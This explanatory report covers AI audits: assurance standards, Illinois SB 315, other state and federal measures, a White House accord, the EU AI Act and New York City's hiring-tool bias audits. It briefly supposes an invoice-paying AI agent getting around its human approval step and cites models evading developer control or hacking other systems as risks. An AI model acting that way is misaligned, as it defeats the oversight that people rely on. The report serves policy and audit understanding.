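# Auditing AI systems: what the rules require and what an audit can verify

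## What an AI audit is and what it needs before it can begin

In an AI audit, someone checks a claim about an AI system, or the company behind it, against set criteria. The auditor must be independent of the party making the claim. The claim may be narrow ("a person approved every payment in March") or broad ("we follow our published safety policy"). Auditing is one form of assurance, in which someone checks a claim and reports on it to give the people who rely on it justified confidence. Investors have long relied on audits of company accounts. AI audits are much newer, and lawmakers have begun to require them.

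Some AI audits examine a single deployed system, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others examine a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify a frontier developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information.

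A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system, which is what people use, consists of the model and the software, instructions and settings around it. An agent is a system that uses tools to take actions such as sending email or changing files. A log is a record of events that software writes automatically while a system runs.

### The parts of an audit

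An audit of lift inspections has every part that an audit of an AI system has. Suppose the owner of an office block states that a qualified engineer inspected all four lifts every month last year. The insurer wants to know whether that is true before renewing the policy, so an auditor checks.

| Part | The lifts | An AI agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Party making the claim | The building's owner | The company that runs the agent |
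| People who rely on the result | The insurer, the tenants | The company's bank, its investors |
| Auditor | An outside firm | An outside firm |
| Claim | "An engineer inspected every lift monthly" | "A person approved every payment in March" |
| Criteria | A maintenance code, in a named edition | The company's approval policy, in the version in force in March |
| Evidence | Signed inspection sheets, invoices, door-entry records | The approval log, the bank's list of payments, interviews |

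Accountants use the same parts under longer names. Their general standard for checking anything other than past financial information is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Auditors from other professions may use it if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. The IAASB amended it in January 2026 to match new ethics rules on using outside experts, whom an AI auditor will often need.

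An accountant would call most AI audits "assurance engagements" and keep the word "audit" for financial statements. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment. Assurance, as the paper defines it, also covers the process of building the system and aims at improvement. Anyone comparing two proposals for an "audit" should first read how each defines the term.

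Much of the difficulty in the lift example comes from the criteria, because two honest auditors could interpret them differently and reach opposite verdicts from the same sheets. "Monthly" could mean once in each calendar month, or never more than 31 days apart. Visits on 1 January and 28 February would satisfy the first reading but not the second. "Inspected" could mean a ride to the top floor or an hour in the machine room.

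The IAASB's rules of thumb are that evidence from outside the audited party is usually more reliable than evidence from inside, direct observation is better than what someone tells the auditor, and a record made at the time is better than a later recollection. The auditor would therefore prefer the contractor's signed sheets to the owner's spreadsheet, while remembering that the contractor wants to keep the contract. Claims about a period are generally harder to check than claims about a moment, since riding the lifts today proves nothing about last March. A conclusion about a process also covers only the period examined. For AI, Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

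### When an auditor should refuse the work

Under ISAE 3000 the auditor has to establish several things before accepting an engagement:

- The auditor is independent, and the team is competent.
- The parties have suitable roles, and someone other than the party responsible for the subject will use the report.
- Auditors can identify the subject of the claim and measure it consistently.
- The criteria are suitable, and the people who rely on the report can see them.
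- The auditor expects to be able to obtain the evidence.
- The conclusion will go into a written report, and the engagement has a rational purpose.

In AI audits, the main problems are with criteria and evidence. The IAASB says suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Relevant criteria produce results that help users make decisions, and complete criteria leave out nothing that could change those decisions. Reliable criteria lead different auditors to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. "The system must treat applicants fairly" is too unreliable to qualify, because one auditor might compare selection rates between groups and another might compare error rates. In the IAASB's example, one evaluator might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved and another by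 repeat purchases within three months.

Criteria set by law, or issued by a recognised expert body after a transparent process, count as suitable unless something suggests otherwise. A company may also write its own, provided that the result does not mislead the users. Auditors of frontier developers may have little to judge them against except the developers' own safety policies. Such a policy can be reliable, meaning precise enough for any auditor to apply, but incomplete because it omits the risk that a customer or a government cares about most. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose when the users helped choose the criteria.

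Evidence can be missing because the client hired the auditor too late, a retention policy deleted the files, the information systems were poor, or the client restricted access. If a company deletes its AI agent's logs after thirty days, an auditor can't use them in autumn to check a claim about spring. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists incomplete documentation and the lack of effective logging among the main organisational obstacles to auditing AI, and notes that developers often regard documentation as optional in a fast-moving industry.

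An auditor who finds a precondition missing must raise it with whoever is commissioning the work. If they cannot fix it, the auditor must decline. The auditor must also decline if the client restricts the scope so tightly that the auditor expects to reach no conclusion. Often a narrower job is possible. The auditor of the lifts can agree to audit the claim about monthly visits, decline to audit the claim that "our lifts are safe", and state this limit clearly in the report.

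When the preconditions are missing, a client can still have a partial examination of an AI system, either as consulting work or as a report of findings without a conclusion. This could well turn up something useful, and a client might reasonably prefer it to nothing. The auditor withholds a conclusion because readers would rely on it without having seen the evidence, and without suitable criteria each of them could interpret it differently. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may accept an assurance engagement without the preconditions only if a law requires it, and may not then present the work as done under the standard.

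### How sure the auditor is, and which errors matter

Auditors can rarely be certain, so a report has to convey how confident the auditor is in its conclusion. It usually gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then words the opinion positively, as in "in our opinion, the owner's statement is correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively, as in "nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the statement is materially wrong."

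With the lifts, limited assurance might mean interviewing the building manager, reading the inspection sheets and checking for missing months. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also study how the sheets are produced, test whether that process works, and compare the sheets with the contractor's invoices and the door-entry records. If a limited check turns up something suspicious, such as a sheet signed by an engineer who was abroad that day, the auditor must go beyond the limited procedures and investigate until it is clear whether the statement is materially wrong.

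Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is expressed as a percentage. Limited assurance can range from just above trivial to just below reasonable, so the report has to summarise what the auditor did, and readers need that summary to judge how far to rely on the conclusion. Reasonable assurance is still not certainty, because auditors test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

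Asking for limited rather than reasonable assurance will not help a client with poor records. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are unsuitable for the other, and the IAASB does not accept a lack of evidence as a reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance once the work has begun.

A misstatement or omission is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions that users base on the claim. The insurer would hardly care if an inspection slipped by two days, but would care if no engineer opened a lift between June and September. Small errors can add up to a material one, and a deliberate error may be material when an honest one of the same size is not. The threshold for materiality is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because it depends on what users need, not on how much work the auditor does.

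If the invoice-paying agent made 40,000 payments in March and three lacked approval, the failure rate would be below one in ten thousand. A reader who wants to know whether the approval routine generally works may not be concerned. But the same reader would be concerned if those three were the largest payments of the month, or if the agent had found a way around the approval step. The auditor has to consider which failures would matter while planning the audit, before seeing the results.

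### What people mistake for an audit

A model evaluation scores a model's behavior on a set of test tasks. An auditor can use the score as evidence only for claims the test bears on. Brundage and colleagues argue that even rigorous evaluations cannot by themselves settle all of a developer's safety and security claims. Risk also arises from computing hardware and from how a company makes decisions. For example, a model that refuses every dangerous request in a test might be stored on a server from which an intruder could copy it. A model can also do harm inside the company before any customer sees it.

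In an audit, the auditor decides which procedures are needed to test the claim. When the client chooses the tests and pays a laboratory to run them, accountants call the work agreed-upon procedures. The laboratory then reports its findings without drawing a conclusion.

In certification, a certifier attests that a product or management system meets a published standard. The certifier usually carries out an audit first, but the certificate may stay on display for years while the system changes. Verma and colleagues describe a similar process in the EU, where independent organisations called notified bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on the market.

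Regulators inspect companies under legal powers. Inspectors can choose their own questions without the company making a claim first, and they can often demand records and impose penalties. A private auditor sees what the contract and the client's cooperation allow, unless a law grants more access.

Readers overlook these differences, and financial auditors call the result the expectation gap. According to the literature review *Audit expectation gap*, Liggio introduced the term in 1974 for the difference between the performance accountants expect and the performance users of financial statements expect. In *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements*, the IAASB consulted on two areas where the gap persists, detecting fraud and assessing whether a company can stay in business.

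The accountants' professional body ACCA (2019) surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries and divided the gap into three parts. The knowledge gap is the difference between what auditors do and what the public thinks they do. The performance gap is the difference between what auditors do and what they are supposed to do. The evolution gap is the difference between what auditors do and what the public wants from them in future.

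The division is useful because the remedies differ. A tenant who sees "independently audited" on a notice in the lobby may conclude that the lifts are safe, when the auditor checked only that an engineer came every month. A clearer notice would correct that misunderstanding, but it wouldn't help if the auditor never opened the inspection sheets, or if tenants want somebody to test the brakes. Testing the brakes would require an audit of a different claim against different criteria. In AI, the performance gap is hard to measure because there is little agreement on what the auditor is supposed to do.

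### The 2020 proposals and the problem they left open

Most of the first auditors of AI systems were outsiders. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, examined COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to predict reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour. Outsiders could usually see only a system's outputs, and they tended to start their audits after the system was already affecting people.

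Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that companies audit their own products before launch. Their procedure has five stages: scoping the audit, mapping the system and the people involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on the results. They illustrated it with two invented clients. One wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wanted a screening tool for child abuse.

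Employees have access that outsiders lack, but they are less independent. They also have to work with whatever criteria and records the company has. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that critics found AI principles vague, but proposed auditing against a company's own principles until better standards arrived. If documents were missing, the auditor could write them or have the product team do so after the fact. That is reasonable for improving a product before launch, but in an independent audit, auditors who wrote the documents would be checking their own evidence. Accountants call this self-review and treat it as a threat to objectivity.

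A few months later, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) turned from principles to what they called verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and argument. They wanted outside auditors to have privileged, secure access to a developer's private information. The auditor could be a private expert organisation or an independent body with government-backed powers to impose sanctions. They also observed that nobody had yet established techniques or best practices for auditing AI, and called for a task force to work out how to conduct audits and who should pay for them.

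That work is unfinished. Kim and colleagues (2026) complain that many approaches to evaluating AI lack concrete standards for judging a system. Accountants have had a dedicated assurance standard for sustainability reports since late 2024, but for AI they are still gathering information. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) lists AI and cybersecurity assurance among new matters proposed for the board's technology catalogue.

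Lawmakers have not waited for clear criteria and adequate records before requiring audits. A legislature can order an audit in a sentence, but it takes far longer to define "fair" or "safe" so that two auditors would apply the word the same way, and to get companies to keep the records an auditor will want a year later. If the law does neither, an auditor working to ISAE 3000 would normally have good reason to decline the job, but the standard makes an exception for engagements required by law. The auditor can then accept the work even though the criteria are still vague and the records still sparse.

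## What the laws on AI audits require and what they leave open

Before planning any work, an auditor needs to know from the legal requirement what claim to check, what criteria to check it against, what access they will have, which records to use, and who will see the result. If the law leaves any of these open, the auditor has to settle it in a contract with the company, which is also paying for the audit.

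Illinois's SB 315 is the only measure on frontier developers covered here that requires an annual independent audit. California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage risk. Six companies have made a voluntary promise to the White House. The EU lets most companies assess their own systems and gives regulators powers to check them.

### Illinois: whom the audit covers and what it checks

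Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places the audit duty on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A recruitment firm that ranks applicants with another company's model has no audit duty under this law.

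Law firms describe the scope of the audit in different ways. Levi and colleagues write that developers must have an outsider audit "their compliance", without saying what they must comply with. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) likewise describes an annual compliance audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a step from transparency to "independent verification", which a reader could take to mean that someone will verify that the models are safe.

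Section 10(d) of the Act requires an independent audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", so the auditor checks compliance only with Section 10.

| Inside the audit (Section 10) | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework on ten topics, and complying with it | Reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours (Section 15) |
| Reviewing the framework yearly, and publishing and justifying material changes within 30 days | Filing an annual disclosure statement about the company and its owners (Section 18) |
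| Publishing a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Protecting whistleblowers (Section 20) |
| Sending the state regular summaries of risk assessments on internal use of models | |
| Making no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | |

Section 17 makes it less clear whether the Illinois audit covers incident reporting. It lets a developer comply with a federal law instead, if state officials designate that law as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", on terms at least as strict as those in the Illinois Act. The drafters seem to have thought the Illinois audit covers incident reporting, but Section 10(d), the operative text, doesn't mention Section 15. The auditor will still come across incidents, because the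 framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them, and the company must follow its framework.

The audit is also limited to catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Discrimination against job applicants, for example, would fall outside the audit.

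Within those limits, some checks are much harder than others. Anyone can check online whether the company published a framework that addresses all ten topics. Checking whether the company complied with it requires internal records. Checking that the company made no misleading statement about catastrophic risk could require the auditor to answer the hardest technical questions, since an announcement that a model "cannot meaningfully help build a weapon" is a statement about catastrophic risk. The Act excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so in practice the auditor may end up checking what evidence the company had when it made the statement.

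### Illinois: the criteria come largely from the company

The ten topics include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying mitigations, securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, using outside assessors, and managing risks from models the company uses internally. For each topic, the framework must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" it. The Act does not set its own thresholds or specify any tests.

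One developer's framework might forbid releasing any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a dangerous virus, while another's forbids release only if the model can guide a novice through every step. Both frameworks address the topic, and an auditor could find both companies fully compliant even if they released equally capable models.

The Act's definition of a framework sets a weak minimum standard, which only a very poor document would fail. It defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so an auditor could reasonably object that a page stating only good intentions contains no protocols.

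The penalties give companies a further reason to keep their frameworks vague. The Illinois General Assembly set a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover. Failing to have the audit is a violation, and so is failing to comply with one's own framework, so a precise promise carries legal risk and a vague one carries very little. Lawyers who review a draft framework will notice this, though the sums may be too small for it to matter much. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

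The Act also requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of the rules for auditing financial statements, and accountants use separate standards to examine other claims. Both sets of standards cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report, but neither contains a test of whether a company adequately secured its model weights.

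The Act also does not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. The report must describe "whether the large frontier developer has substantially complied", and a limited-assurance conclusion, that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest noncompliance, would hardly meet that requirement. The wording seems to call for a positive opinion, and so for reasonable assurance, but a company could argue that limited assurance, which is cheaper, is enough.

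### Illinois: auditors, access and records

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. Illinois does not license or register auditors. The Act also does not expressly stop a firm from helping to write a framework one year and auditing compliance with it the next, although the report must disclose conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them.

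The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. This is a strong right to documents, but it is less clear whether it extends to interviewing engineers or running tests on a model, so a careful auditor would write both into the contract.

The company may impose security measures in return. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These precautions are sensible for files that would help an intruder steal a model, but they can conflict with the auditing standards that the Act refers to. ISAE 3000, for example, requires an auditor to document the work well enough for another experienced auditor to follow it, which an auditor can't do without taking notes. One solution is for the auditor to write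 full working papers and leave them in a locked room at the company, provided that the company can't alter them.

The Act does little to ensure that useful records exist. A developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, and must keep whatever it redacts from published documents for five years. The Act's operative sections don't require it to keep test results, logs of internal use, or minutes of the meeting at which executives approved a release. The right to "all materials reasonably necessary" doesn't help if the company has already deleted the materials.

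The audit report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, so the auditor can report missing records as a weakness in those controls. A developer can also promise in its own framework to keep particular records for a stated time. Section 10 would then require the developer to keep that promise, and the auditor could check whether it did.

The Act requires a large developer to retain an auditor annually, but it doesn't set a deadline for finishing the audit or specify what period the audit must cover. The duty to have a framework and comply with it and the duty to retain an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor working in the first weeks of that year would have almost no compliance to examine. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

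### Illinois: what the report contains and who reads it

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people to implement them and given them real authority;
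- the names of those who worked on the audit;
- procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts that exist;
- the method, and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The account of method and evidence will be the most useful part of an audit report for an outsider, because auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion whether they read the policy and interviewed two managers or compared the release log with the test records for every model.

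Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer, rather than the auditor, decides what to redact. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

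Officials who ask for access to the report see it with the same redactions. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps because the developer volunteered it or through a lawsuit. But Section 10 gives them no right to it. A developer could redact the details of its worst deviation on security grounds, and the officials who enforce the Act would have to decide whether to challenge the redaction without having read the passage.

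### California, New York, Virginia and Congress

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same core template, after California (SB 53) and New York (the amended RAISE Act). Both earlier laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Neither requires an audit, and Latham & Watkins find no counterpart to the Illinois audit in either. An early draft of the RAISE Act required an annual independent audit, but New York's legislators dropped the clause.

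California's SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far it involved third-party evaluators in assessing a model's catastrophic risks. A developer may also commission an audit to make its disclosures more credible, in which case it chooses which claim is audited, which criteria apply and who reads the report.

Two other California bills address who the auditors should be. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers against them. Certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits over harm. The certifier would set the criteria rather than the developer, which is an improvement, but developers could choose among certifiers, and a lenient one might attract more business. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct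 by auditors, but it would not settle what they should audit.

Virginia has chosen to study a licensing system for auditors before requiring anyone to hire a licensed auditor. Licensing could screen out incompetent auditors and let the state revoke a dishonest firm's licence, but it would not settle what counts as an adequate safeguard.

In Congress, the VET AI Act, which Senators Hickenlooper and Capito first introduced in 2024, would have the federal standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for internal and external checks of AI systems. These guidelines could supply some of the missing criteria. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme for advanced systems and bar developers from deploying those systems unless they take part. A government evaluator could have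 far better access than a private auditor, but it would test models rather than audit a company's claims. Neither bill matches the Illinois audit closely enough for a developer to use it as the federal substitute that Section 17 allows.

### The White House accord: auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord on what it terms "super intelligence". The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the accord asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

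- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and preventing models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working;
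- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Large companies have long arranged their financial controls in much the same way, and the arrangement is sound. The board committee is particularly important to auditors because without it they would have to report problems to the managers responsible for them.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law over time.

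It originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, including what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes as an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the full list from the White House's statement:

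| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt at least minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

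As Stan observes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also odd, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. Under ISAE 3000, the criteria should come first. The auditor could use the first month to comment on the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write them has a self-review problem when judging the company against them.

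The claim under the accord, that the controls are working, is broader than the claim in Illinois. A company could follow its framework fully and still have controls that fail to stop a model from breaking into someone else's system. To check that controls work, an auditor needs to know what they are supposed to prevent and how often they are allowed to fail. The accord lets the companies decide both, and they have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

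The words "auditor or evaluator" are also broad. A laboratory that runs tests chosen by the company could count as an evaluator, even if it never looks at how the company decides whether to release a model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules, but the published accounts of the accord support the criticism.

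### The EU: self-assessment, outside assessment and late standards

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for hiring, school admissions and credit scoring, and safety components of some regulated products, such as medical devices. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration that the system conforms.

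For a hiring tool, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. No outsider takes part, so this is not an audit in the sense used here, though a customer who sees the declaration may well think there has been one.

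Outside assessment is mainly for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, and for AI in products that already need outside approval under their own safety laws. An independent notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. The Act allows it to obtain the training and test data where necessary, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If it has exhausted other reasonable means, it can also ask for access to the model itself, including its parameters.

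Harmonised standards are supposed to define what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means for a given system, which both providers and notified bodies need to know. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, and anyone who disputes the provider's claim has to overcome that presumption. An international ISO standard carries no such presumption unless the EU adopts it in this way.

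Missing standards affect the two groups differently. A provider of a biometric system may choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which is an outside assessor. A provider of a hiring tool assesses itself in either case, so without standards it also decides for itself what the requirements mean.

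Late standards were a main reason for postponing the duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If an auditor is asked today whether a hiring tool "complies with the AI Act", they should point out that the Act's main high-risk duties do not apply yet and offer to check the tool's readiness against named articles instead.

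The EU has stronger record-keeping rules than Illinois. A provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality-system documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after putting the system on the market. The Act has separate rules on logs. The provider must give authorities the full documentation on request, but the public can usually see only an entry in an EU database.

General-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build, come under different rules, which have applied since August 2025. Their providers must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them (including by trying to provoke bad behaviour), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.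 The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, belongs in this category.

None of this requires an annual audit. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Its signatories commit to using independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission decides when to use these regulatory inspection powers.

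### Should the law set the criteria?

Legislators have decent reasons for stating principles and leaving the details to others. Illinois passed its Act in May 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028, so a list of required tests in the statute could have been obsolete before anyone used it. Waiting for a standards body to write the list can cause delay, as the EU's postponements show. Detailed rules can also encourage a company to prepare its models for the prescribed tests and neglect a related danger that the tests don't cover. An auditor working from a broad duty to manage catastrophic risk has more freedom to ask about that danger.

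Expectations under the Illinois Act can also rise without an amendment. Each framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice. As these improve, a framework that ignores them will become harder to defend.

The objection is that if the law supplies no audit criteria, they will come from the company under audit. Suppose a cautious developer promises to run twelve tests before each release and misses one. Its competitor promises to test "as appropriate" and runs three. The cautious developer's report lists a material deviation, which could cost it a million dollars, while the competitor's report lists none. A customer comparing the reports will draw the wrong conclusion about which company is safer, even though both auditors did their jobs properly.

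That objection seems stronger than the case for leaving everything open, but it doesn't mean legislators should write the tests. Rules on capability thresholds and test methods could become obsolete, because both change with the technology. That risk hardly applies to rules on the period an audit covers, the auditor's reporting deadline, the strength of assurance, how long a company must keep its test records, or whether an auditor may have advised on the controls under review. Accountants have had rules on most of these matters for decades, even as the businesses they audit changed greatly. Illinois settled several such points, including contingent fees and the contents of the report, and could have settled the rest with one more page of text.

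Whether companies set strict enough thresholds depends largely on whether they feel pressure from having to publish their frameworks. Anyone can read an Illinois framework, and customers, insurers or journalists may complain that it promises too little. Supporters of principle-level law are counting on developers to care about such criticism. If developers don't, a regulator or standards body will have to set minimum content and revise it often. New York City's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act have already put audit requirements of this general kind into practice.

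The table gives the five answers for measures that are now law or that companies have agreed to. It leaves out bills and studies.

| Measure | What claim? | Against what criteria? | With what access? | From which records? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer substantially complied with Section 10, including its own framework | Section 10 and the developer's framework | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Whatever the developer kept; no duty to keep logs or test results | The public and state officials, in redacted form |
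| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit required | The developer's choice, if it commissions one | By contract | By contract | The developer's choice |
| White House accord (auditor hired by 31 December 2026) | The company's safety controls are working | Internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 | Not set | Not set | The board committee; no duty to publish |
| EU AI Act: high-risk, self-assessment | The system meets the Act's requirements | The Act, with harmonised standards where they exist | The provider checks itself | Technical documentation, kept for ten years | Authorities on request; a database entry for the public |
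| EU AI Act: high-risk, notified body | The same | The same | Documentation and data; the model itself as a last resort | The same, plus the notified body's own tests | The provider and authorities; the certificate shows the outcome |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | No regular audit; the Commission may investigate compliance | The Act, with a voluntary code of practice | Documents, the model and source code, at the Commission's demand | Technical documentation and the provider's evaluations | The Commission |

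## What required audits have shown so far: hiring tools in New York and large platforms in the EU

New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the EU have published yearly audits since late 2024. The city prescribes a short calculation, while the EU asks auditors to judge whether a platform complied with dozens of duties, many of which depend on the meaning of words such as "timely" or "proportionate". Both requirements have been in effect long enough for outsiders to count the results.

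### New York: the calculation

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores CVs, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines a group's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward.

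| Group | Applicants | Chosen | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| B | 400 | 120 | 30% | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |

The auditor calculates these figures for each sex, for each race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal bias that doesn't appear in the separate figures. Suppose four groups of equal size apply, and the tool selects 50% of Black men and white women but 30% of Black women and white men. The selection rate is 40% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants alike, so every separate ratio is 1.00, but the ratio for Black women is 0.60 (30% divided by 50%).

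Some tools give scores and leave the choice to the employer. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that for these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it. This method can miss a large bias among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers and 45 of them are men, men have a 9% chance of an interview and women have a 1% chance. An auditor who did only the required minimum would still report an impact ratio of 1.00.

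### New York: what the figures leave out

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example may publish its 0.75 and keep using the tool. That figure is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold that US federal guidelines treat as a sign of possible discrimination. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could cite the published ratio in a lawsuit.

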